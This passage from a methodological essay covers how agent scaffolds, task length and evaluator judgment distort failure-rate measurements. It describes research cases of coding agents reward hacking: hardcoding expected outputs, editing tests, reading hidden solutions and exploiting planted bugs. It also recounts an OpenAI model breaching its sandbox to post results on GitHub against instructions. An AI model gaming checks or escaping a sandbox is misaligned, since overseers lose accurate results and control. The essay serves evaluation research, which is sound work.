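Some comparisons show large effects from changing the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Morph leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That is a difference of 9.5 points, whereas six leading models in the standard scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other. The paper also cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap between the same two scaffolds was nearly 48 points.

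In February 2026, METR compared two commercial scaffolds with its own simpler ones and found no clear difference in time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. METR then resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but Triframe's advantage was not statistically significant.

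These results are stronger evidence against a very large difference than against a moderate one, because the time horizon estimates are so uncertain. They also come from fully autonomous runs, whereas people usually watch and correct agents in Claude Code and Codex.

Dan and colleagues found that the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. Because failures were rare, even the scaffold's small share of the variance can mean a large relative change in the failure rate. Averaged over the three models, agents failed 4.8% of tasks in the best scaffold, OpenCode, and 7.8% in the worst, Pi, or 1.6 times as many. The model Inkling failed 8.4% in OpenCode and 15.9% in Pi.

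Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice among comparable leading models. They cite striking individual cases, which do not show the size of a typical effect. Whether the scaffold or the model matters more also depends on how different the models are. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a range of 51.5 points among six models in SWE-agent, but these included GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are generations apart. Dan and colleagues tested three models, and Inkling was well behind the other two. Without Inkling, the average difference between models is 0.9 points, and the largest average difference between scaffolds is 0.8 points.

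The choice of scaffolds to compare also affects the result. Dan and colleagues compared three coding scaffolds on coding tasks, while the 34-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from replacing a coding scaffold with a general-purpose one.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

A capable model might compensate for a poor scaffold, in which case the problem would shrink as models improve. Mehtiyev and Assunção found evidence of this in three generations of Claude models. The gap between two scaffolds was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

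The gaps are not all between the same two scaffolds, however. The first two are between SWE-agent and OpenHands, and the third is between OpenHands and Sonar. The choice of scaffolds also affects the size of the gap. Another scaffold, from EPAM-AI, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and including it widens that model's gap from 3.8 to 10.2 points.

Two agents running the same model in different scaffolds also became more likely to succeed or fail on the same tasks, with matching results on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some increase is inevitable as both agents approach a perfect score, but both figures are well above the roughly 49% and 67% expected by chance at the agents' success rates.

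Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds, but he later rejected the prediction. His three scaffolds were ReAct, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder of two levels of GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate ranged from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a 28-point gap that was the largest in the study.

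The 28 points exclude the runs that ended with the page-fetching error, and the gap is only 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The per-model counts that Starace published make it possible to compare only the two scaffolds with the same tools:

| Model | Gap across all three scaffolds | Gap between the two with the same tools |
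|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 4 points |

For the three Claude models, the gap in the last column is smaller for more capable models, as Starace had predicted and as Mehtiyev and Assunção found. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, since it was at least as accurate as Sonnet in every scaffold but had a larger gap. Most of these results could be explained if stronger models depend less on how the scaffold organizes their work but still depend on the tools and context it gives them. This may also explain the 9.5-point difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, where the tools and context were among the things that changed. No study has tested this explanation directly.

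### Similar scores with different failures

Two scaffolds can have similar failure rates but fail in different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models (Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5) in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

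The types of failure differed much more. In the Goose scaffold, most were reasoning errors. In OpenHands-SDK, agents typically failed at checking their work or ran out of turns. In OpenCode, they got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. Both models showed the same pattern in each scaffold, so the scaffolds probably caused the differences. With only two models and 50 tasks, the study cannot show how general these patterns are.

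Suppose an older agent in OpenHands-SDK and a newer one in OpenCode each fail 40 of 100 tasks. The older agent runs out of turns 20 times and gets stuck in an idle loop 5 times, while the newer one runs out of turns 5 times and idles 20 times. The newer model seems four times as likely to idle, but the change of scaffold could account for the whole difference. The equal totals don't rule this out, because they don't show how either model would have behaved in the other scaffold.

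Vats and Golev also found that scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task. Since pass rates were similar, failures per million tokens could differ by roughly the same factor. Failure rates per step have the same problem, because scaffolds differ in how many steps they take.

METR's overall comparison found no clear difference, but METR did notice particular mistakes. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway, which may have been partly because Claude Code encourages the model to keep to-do lists. METR did not count these mistakes in both scaffolds, so it is unclear whether the scaffold, the model or the combination caused them.

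Recovery from errors also varied by scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace's agents reached the right answer in 38% of ReAct runs that had a tool error, compared with 57% of such runs in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. An evaluator who changed scaffolds between model generations could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the model's ability to recover.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

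Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how well a set of scores would hold up under different test conditions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to nine sets of agent tasks, with almost 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They divided the variation in success, measured in log-odds, into parts. Four of these parts affect the ranking of models:

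- V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, across all tasks and scaffolds.
- V_MT is the variance from models being better or worse at particular tasks than their overall ability suggests.
- V_MS is the variance from models being better or worse in particular scaffolds.
- V_E is the remaining variance, including chance.

If every model attempts T tasks in each of K scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

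R_models = V_M ÷ (V_M + V_MT/T + V_MS/K + V_E/(T × K))

A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds of a similar kind, and 0 means the scores give no information about the ranking. The formula omits average task difficulty and average scaffold quality because they affect every model equally and so don't change the ranking.

Ranking complete systems is easier, since the scaffold is then part of what is ranked. Two more quantities enter the formula. V_S is the variance from some scaffolds being better overall, and V_ST is the variance from scaffolds being better at particular tasks. The reliability is

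R_systems = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) ÷ (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_E)/T)

As an invented example, let V_S be 0.5, V_E be 3.29 (the value in the researchers' statistical model) and the other variances be 1. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.96 for ranking systems but only 0.64 for ranking models. The next table shows how the reliability for models changes when a laboratory divides its runs differently.

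| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability for ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |

Adding tasks reduces V_MT/T and V_E/(T × K) but not V_MS/K, so with two scaffolds, reliability in this example cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. If a model happens to suit both scaffolds unusually well, running it on a thousand more tasks will measure that advantage more precisely without removing it.

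Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

These estimates are rough because each set of tasks had only two or three scaffolds. Usually one was general-purpose and another was specialized for the tasks, so the differences may be larger than those between two ordinary scaffolds. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, even if the test is good, because V_M is then small.

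Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on every set of tasks. A failure rate is a score, so the general quality of the scaffold affects it directly. V_S drops out of a comparison between two models only when both run in the same scaffolds.

### One scaffold, the best scaffold or several

Running every model in one common scaffold is the easiest way to avoid mistaking the effect of a scaffold for a difference between models. However, the result applies only to that scaffold, and another could reverse it. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 25% of runs and GPT-5.5 failed 22% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. In the scaffold that plans first, Gemini failed 14% and GPT-5.5 failed 18%. With only 86 questions, these differences could be due to chance. METR saw a similar pattern in preliminary tests, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct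 and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would favor one of them.

Using the same scaffold for every model can also favor one generation of models. An old scaffold may compensate for weaknesses that newer models do not have, and a new one may produce more text than fits in an older model's context window.

Testing each model in its best scaffold shows what users can get from it, but the comparison is fair only if the testers put similar effort into each model's scaffold. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the others. If a newer model gets more of this work, part of its apparent improvement comes from the engineers' work on the scaffold.

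Choosing the best of several scaffolds also favors lucky results. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 20% with each of three scaffolds, and a laboratory tests each scaffold on a separate set of 100 tasks. The lowest of the three measured rates will average about 17%. To avoid this bias, the laboratory can choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the failure rate on another.

The scaffold with the fewest failed tasks may not have the lowest rate of a particular failure mode. A researcher who measures how often a model games tests, for example, may get an atypical rate from a scaffold chosen for its high scores.

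A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold, so it can separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. In the SWE-bench Verified results for the two Claude models, switching from the older model to the newer one reduced the failure rate by 33.0 points in SWE-agent and 17.4 in OpenHands, an average of 25.2. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands reduced it by 19.4 points for the older model and 3.8 for the newer one, an average of 11.6. The two averages add up to the 36.8-point difference between the older model in SWE-agent and the newer one in OpenHands. The separate figures are more informative than the averages because the newer model's advantage was almost twice as large in SWE-agent as in OpenHands.

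A second scaffold doubles the number of runs, but a laboratory can offset part of the increase by using fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues calculate that the full set of evaluations they studied cost more than $47,000, and that a more even division of tasks would be about as reliable for around $19,000. Using fewer tasks leaves too few cases to count of failures that occur in only a few percent of runs, so a crossed design is most practical for common failures.

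Two scaffolds are enough to reveal a result that depends heavily on the choice of scaffold. A laboratory that wants to know whether a failure mode has become rarer between model generations should run both models in the old scaffold and the new one. It should count the failures separately in each scaffold, because an average would hide a fall in one and a rise in the other. Laboratories also need to keep working copies of their old scaffolds to run new models in.

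## How single failure modes vary with length, difficulty and capability

With the scaffold fixed and the tasks matched, researchers can study what makes one particular failure mode more or less common. Suppose its rate rises by b percentage points each time tasks become ten times as long, and falls by c points from one model generation to the next on the same tasks. If people give the newer generation tasks L times as long, and the two effects simply add, then

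change in rate = b × log₁₀ L − c

With b at 6, c at 4 and the same improvement in the model each time, the rate falls by 1.1 points if the new tasks are three times as long, stays the same if they are 10^(c/b), or 4.6, times as long, and rises by 2 points if they are ten times as long.

The best-measured example is reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing the work the check was meant to verify. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program might copy the expected outputs from the test file. Researchers agree that cases like this count as reward hacking but disagree about which others do, which affects how their results compare.

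### Program size and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The smallest was a parser for the data format JSON, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run one set of tests while they worked, but a second set stayed hidden. For a database, the visible tests checked features such as joining and grouping records one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them in a single query. The specification required the combinations too, so a correct program would pass both sets. The researchers measured reward hacking as

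gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gap grew with program size. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines.

Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Part of the increase may come from the language or the kind of program, since seven of the nine smallest programs were in Python and all the programs of 25,000 lines or more were in C or Go. Some large gaps may also be partly due to chance. One database task had only 11 hidden tests, so a single failure widened its gap by 9 points.

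Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps on average, but there were exceptions. Claude Code, running the strong model Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested.

### What the gap measures

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to the share of hidden tests that the model failed. Stronger models would probably fail fewer hidden tests, and larger programs would probably fail more, even if no agent tried to game the tests.

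Four programs from the study show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, final version | 97% | 0% | 97 points | The agent stored the expected outputs in a table |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points | The agent wrote a real but incomplete compiler |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points | Features worked separately but not together |
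| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points | The compiler accepted invalid programs |

The first compiler is clearly a case of reward hacking. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its scaffold selected the version with the best visible score, and so chose the table over the real compiler.

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues write that the database's failure to combine features was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking", and they found such failures far more common than deliberate exploits. The supervised compiler had a gap even though its developers never used *SpecBench*'s visible tests. They relied on another test suite, which contained no invalid programs.

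In another experiment, agents could see some tests that combined features. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents had been able to combine the features but had no incentive to. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other programs, probably because the agents lacked the ability. Only a gap caused by a lack of incentive is close to reward hacking.

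The gap between visible and hidden test pass rates can also rise and then fall as agents improve. An agent whose program passes no tests has a gap of zero. Suppose three generations of an agent pass 20%, 70% and 98% of visible tests and 15%, 35% and 80% of hidden ones. Their gaps are 5, 35 and 18 points, although each generation writes better programs than the last.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, kept the tasks the same and varied how long agents worked on them. Three models tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible check timed each piece alone, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole model. The gap between success on the check and success at the real aim grew from 26.4 points after 10 rounds to 57.8 points after 100. But making one piece of code faster often does little for the whole, so the gap includes honest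 work as well as hacks.

### Planted ways to cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking directly by planting ways to cheat in simple games. Models played in a ReAct scaffold with a simulated file system. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code with a bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug filled in short guesses with letters of the secret word. The software recorded a hack whenever a model read the solution or exploited the bug.

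Each game had five levels of difficulty:

| Game | Easiest level | Hardest level | Length of the game at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 guesses allowed | 2 guesses allowed | Shorter |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 7 disks | Longer (at least 127 moves instead of 7) |
| 15-Puzzle, in which the player slides tiles into order | Shuffled with 5 moves | Shuffled with 50 moves | Usually longer |

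Five models played each game 10 times at each level, for 750 runs in total. Most models hacked more often as the games got harder. With only 10 runs per level, a model that hacks in 3 of them could have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The similar pattern across models and games is therefore more convincing than any single curve.

Wordle's harder levels are shorter, so longer play can't explain a rise in hacking there. Extra chances to look for the solution can't explain it either, because reading files did not use up guesses. In the other two games, difficulty and length increase together, so their effects can't be separated.

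Hacking also requires some ability. In a second experiment, Roth and colleagues made the Wordle solution harder to find over six levels, from telling the model where it was to encrypting it in a crowded file system. In 30 runs per model at each level, hacking became less common as the solution got harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when told the location and never otherwise. A more capable model might therefore hack less because it can win without cheating, or more because it can find the solution.

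Neither effect clearly dominates in the main comparison of 12 models on 21 games. The models' average hack rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The correlation between these rates and the models' win rates in games without a hack, a rough measure of capability, was 0.33, but it fell to 0.08 when the weakest model was excluded. Results also depended on the type of hack. For example, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs.

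A model is more likely to hack at some point in a longer run, even when the individual games are equally hard. In one experiment, three models each played 10 games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times. Models often played several games before they first hacked, and after that they almost always hacked again. A test that stopped after one game would miss most of the hacking.

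### Newer models on the same problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Agents had 10 minutes per problem and could read or edit the test files. The study counted two behaviors as reward hacking: writing the expected answers into the program (or reading them from the test file), and changing the tests to make them easier to pass.

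In a test of 10 models in one common scaffold, Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less if they solved more problems, and newer ones hacked less than older ones. This trend is based on only four models, and the oldest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hacked unusually often. Across all developers, hacking showed no significant trend over time.

Gabor and colleagues warn that hacking may not have become less common, but may have moved to harder tasks. A model has little reason to hack a problem that it can solve. As models improve, a fixed set of problems contains fewer that they can't solve, and so fewer occasions for hacking. In the following invented example, agents hack only when they can't find an honest solution:

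| | Older model | Newer model, same problems | Newer model, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems it can solve honestly | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Hack rate on the other problems | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Hack rate on all problems | 3% | 1% | 5% |

On the original problems, the newer model hacks two thirds less often than the older one, even though it is more likely to hack when stuck. If users then give it harder problems, its hack rate is higher than the older model's. *EvilGenie* measures the change from the first column to the second, but users may experience the change from the first to the third.

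The results also depend heavily on a few faulty problems. In nine of the 154, the tests either contradicted the problem description or accepted only one of several correct answers. The researchers reported these separately when they tested three companies' coding products, each in its own scaffold. The table shows how many times each product wrote test answers into its program:

| Product and model | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
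|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 (0%) | 2 (22%) |

The faulty problems make up 6% of the set but account for 9 of the 13 cases. If a new version of the set had 18 faulty problems instead of 9, Codex's expected rate would rise from 3.2% to 5.8% without any change in the agent. Some of these hacks are also less objectionable, since an agent may have had no honest way to pass.

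But a faulty test doesn't always lead to hacking. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with *ImpossibleBench*, in which researchers altered tests so that only wrong answers would pass. On its contest problems, GPT-5 hacked about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. Models may be more willing to copy a correct answer, even an arbitrary one, than a wrong one.

The measured rate of hacking also depends on how hacking is defined. On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not all, such as solving small cases and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify these shortcuts as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. Including them would raise Claude Code's rate on sound problems from about 2% to 23%. In *SpecBench*, a similar shortcut would widen the gap if it passed the visible tests and failed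 the hidden ones.

### Forgetting and planning errors on longer tasks

Other failure modes may depend on length more directly, because an agent in a long run has more to plan and remember. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with a set of tasks called HORIZON. They lengthened short tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, in more than 3,100 runs in total.

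Success fell steeply with length. On the robot tasks, it dropped from 92.6% at the shortest of four levels to 7.4% at the longest for the GPT-5 model, and from 96.3% to 3.7% for Claude. (The published percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which would fit nine tasks run three times at each level.)

Wang, Bai and colleagues report that the mix of failures also shifted, with planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier restriction, becoming dominant as tasks required more steps. Their chart of failure types combines all lengths within each kind of task, so it doesn't show how large the shift was. Part of the shift also follows from the choice of categories, because three of the seven, including forgetting and running out of memory, describe problems that the researchers consider rare in short tasks.

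A failure mode's share of failures can also fall while its rate per run rises. Suppose planning errors cause 60% of GPT-5's failures on the shortest robot tasks and 40% on the longest. Because nearly all the long runs fail, planning errors cause 37% of them to fail, compared with 4% of the short runs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem in the company's own models, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember them, and says it then stayed aligned through longer runs. If so, training can reduce the effect of length itself, which is b in the formula at the start of this section. OpenAI gave no rates, so we don't know how much worse the models were on long runs or how much the training helped.

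The same account includes a case where greater capability made a failure more likely. Staff told a model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the public contest the experiment came from asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting there because they did not find a way out of the sandbox. A count of successful breaches would show the newer model as worse, even if the earlier ones had been just as willing to break the rule.

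### Which designs separate the effects

To separate the effects of length, difficulty and capability, a study has to vary one and hold the others constant. The studies differ in how fully they do this.

| Study | What varied | Effect that the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, Wordle | Number of guesses; model | Difficulty, apart from longer play |
| Roth and colleagues, other two games | Difficulty and length together; model | Harder and longer games combined |
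| Roth and colleagues, 10 games in a row | Number of games already played | Length of the run |
| Gabor and colleagues, common scaffold | Model | Differences between models on these problems |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | Number of required steps; model | Length, within one kind of task |
| Zhao and colleagues, main study | Program size, language and type; model | None of the three for reward hacking, because the gap includes inability |

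Records of ordinary use are worse than any of these, because length, difficulty and capability all rise together in them. Statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate the three unless some strong models received easy tasks and some weak models received hard ones.

Researchers could combine the strengths of several of these studies by planting ways to cheat in tasks of three lengths and three levels of difficulty, then running two generations of models on all nine combinations in the same scaffold. Running each model 84 times on each combination would give 756 runs per model, about the number of independent runs needed to tell a hack rate of 3% from one of 6%. The same runs would also show, less precisely, whether the newer model's advantage shrinks on longer or harder tasks. If it does, a single value of c would not be enough to predict the trend, because the improvement between generations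 would depend on which tasks people assigned.

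## Opportunity, detection and scoring in failure counts

Even on identical tasks in the same scaffold, two agents that are equally prone to a particular kind of failure can have different failure counts. One agent may get further into its tasks and so have more chances to fail in that way. Reviewers may find a smaller share of the failures in longer runs. The count also depends on how evaluators choose to score runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of budget.

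### Getting far enough to fail

Suppose an agent has to write a report, get approval and publish it, and the failure mode is publishing without approval. An agent that never finishes the report cannot make this mistake. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs each of an older and a newer agent:

| | Older agent | Newer agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the publishing stage | 200 (20%) | 900 (90%) | × 4.5 |
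| Runs that publish without approval | 20 | 36 | × 1.8 |
| Rate per run | 2% | 3.6% | +80% |
| Rate per opportunity | 10% | 4% | −60% |

The first rate is the product of two others:

rate per run = share of runs with an opportunity × failure rate at the opportunity

The newer agent is less than half as likely to skip approval when it has a report ready. Its users still see more unapproved reports per 1,000 runs, because it finishes so many more reports.

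Statisticians call this competing risks, where one event prevents another. A patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease, so a group with many cancer deaths may have few deaths from heart disease without having healthier hearts. Similarly, an agent that crashes or gives up early cannot fail later in the run.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, with each of the 8,509 steps labeled by human experts as correct, neutral or wrong. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. The researchers explain that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could add more wrong steps.

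Their labeling rule strengthens this effect because it also counts every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrects that error. An agent that makes its first mistake at step 4 and stops there has 75% correct steps. One that makes its first mistake at step 10 and builds on it through step 20 has only 45%, although it got further before making a mistake.

The kind of mistake can also depend on how far a run gets. In the customer-service conversations that Fan and colleagues included, first errors tended to come late, often because the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request from the user. An agent that gave up after a few messages would rarely have broken a policy.

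### Defining an opportunity in advance

Researchers should define an opportunity before they see which runs failed. Otherwise they may notice the chance to cheat in runs where the agent cheated and overlook the same chance in runs where it did not, which would inflate the rate. The definition should also depend on the agent's situation, not on its response.

| Failure mode | Usable definition of an opportunity | Poor definition |
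|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | A test is failing and the agent has permission to edit it | The agent opens the test file |
| Publishing without approval | The report is finished, the publishing tool works and nobody has approved the report | The agent tries to publish |
| Falsely claiming success | The agent sends its final message while a required check is still failing | The agent claims success |

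A poor definition of opportunity can hide an improvement. Suppose every time an agent opens a test file counts as an opportunity to game the tests. If a newer agent opens these files less often because it is less inclined to game them, its opportunities fall along with its failures, and its failure rate may stay the same.

The definition must also specify whether a run can contain several opportunities. An agent that fails at 4% of opportunities will fail at least once in 11.5% of runs with three independent opportunities. Its failure rate per run would be higher than that of an agent that fails at 10% of opportunities but gets only one per run.

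A rate per opportunity can still be misleading if two agents reach their opportunities on different mixes of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and both agents skip approval in 2% of opportunities on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. The older agent reaches the publishing stage on 38% of easy tasks and 2% of hard tasks, and the newer agent on 100% and 80%. The older agent's overall rate per opportunity is 2.4%, and the newer agent's is 5.6%. The newer agent looks more than twice as bad, although both skip approval at the same rate on each kind of task.

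Reporting easy and hard tasks separately would fix the problem in this example. A more thorough solution is to start both agents from the same saved point, just before the opportunity. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* did something similar by testing a model on the same partial runs before and after training. However, an agent that starts from another agent's partial run may behave differently than it would after its own work.

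Some failure modes have no useful rate per opportunity. An agent can make a false statement or delete the wrong file at almost any step, so the rate per opportunity is close to a rate per step and depends on how the scaffold divides work into steps. Agents can also create their own opportunities, as the OpenAI model did when it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Counting only runs with an open sandbox would leave out the work of opening it, which is part of the failure.

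Sometimes the older agent has too few opportunities to fail. If it reached the publishing stage in 20 of 100 runs and never skipped approval, its true failure rate per opportunity could still be as high as 14%. In these cases, researchers can report the rate per run together with how far each agent got.

### Judging long runs

People can't read every step of thousands of long runs, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges by asking each to label every step of a run. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human experts on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs.

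The judges' accuracy fell on the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks, by 4 to 13 percentage points for labeling steps and by 11 to 22 points for locating the first error. A judge that detects a failure but picks the wrong step still counts the run correctly, so the drop in locating errors doesn't show how many more failures the judges missed. The longest runs may also have been on harder tasks, so length alone may not explain the drop.

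To correct a failure rate, researchers need two other measures:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of runs with the failure that the judge flags.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of runs without the failure that the judge leaves unflagged.

A judge with low sensitivity misses many failures, which makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% for both short and long runs, and the judge never raises a false alarm. If the judge catches 90% of failures on short runs and 60% on long ones, the measured rates are 9% and 6%. A laboratory that moved from short to long tasks would see the measured rate fall by a third without any change in the agent.

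False alarms have the opposite effect. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, independently of one another, it will flag 1% of clean 10-step runs (1 − 0.999^10) and 18% of clean 200-step runs (1 − 0.999^200). Fan and colleagues found that the two judges they examined most closely were biased toward labeling steps as correct, which hides errors, but that judges also rejected some correct steps by applying rules that did not exist.

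With both kinds of mistake, the measured rate is

measured rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 82% |
| Measured rate | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| Corrected rate | 8.9 ÷ 89 = 10% | 4.2 ÷ 42 = 10% |

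Here, false alarms outweigh missed failures, and the measured rate is more than double the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate only if the sensitivity and specificity are accurate. If the specificity on long runs were 80% instead of 82%, the corrected rate would be 5.5%, not 10%. Estimating a specificity of about 82% to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,400 labeled clean runs. The sensitivity and specificity must also apply to the agent and run lengths in the comparison, because a judge that works well on an older agent's short runs may not do so on a newer agent's long ones.

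Labeled runs are scarce, and METR released its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) because developers of monitoring tools had few realistic examples on which to measure accuracy. The dataset contains 10,919 labeled agent transcripts. Researchers prompted the behavior in some of them, and a judge may detect prompted behavior at a different rate than the same behavior when it arises naturally.

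Many evaluators have people check the runs that a judge flags. In METR's scaffold tests, for example, a language model scanned every run for cheating and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. The human review removes false alarms but cannot catch failures that the model missed. To estimate how many the model missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

### When users are the detectors

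In ordinary use, the user may be the only person who notices a failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. It counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so it missed mistakes that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

Sessions in command-line tools were longer than those in code editors (a median of 5 user messages compared with 3) but had fewer recorded failures per user message (0.051 compared with 0.132). Developers may have had better experiences with command-line agents. But they also tend to delegate larger jobs to these agents, and they may check the details less closely and so object to a smaller share of the mistakes.

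The judge also saw less of the agent's work in long sessions. To keep transcripts manageable, the researchers cut agent turns to at most 5,000 characters in short sessions and 500 in very long ones. They kept user messages in full, so the judge could still see a user's objection but might not see what it referred to. Two people who checked 30 sessions gave the judge an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding the failures. That is a good score overall, but it doesn't show whether the judge missed more failures in the longest sessions.

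A language model first flagged 29,896 possible failures, and a second pass rejected 46% of them as unsupported by the conversation. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the remaining cases and confirmed 93%.

### Three scores for the same runs

After evaluators find a failure, they still have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

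METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

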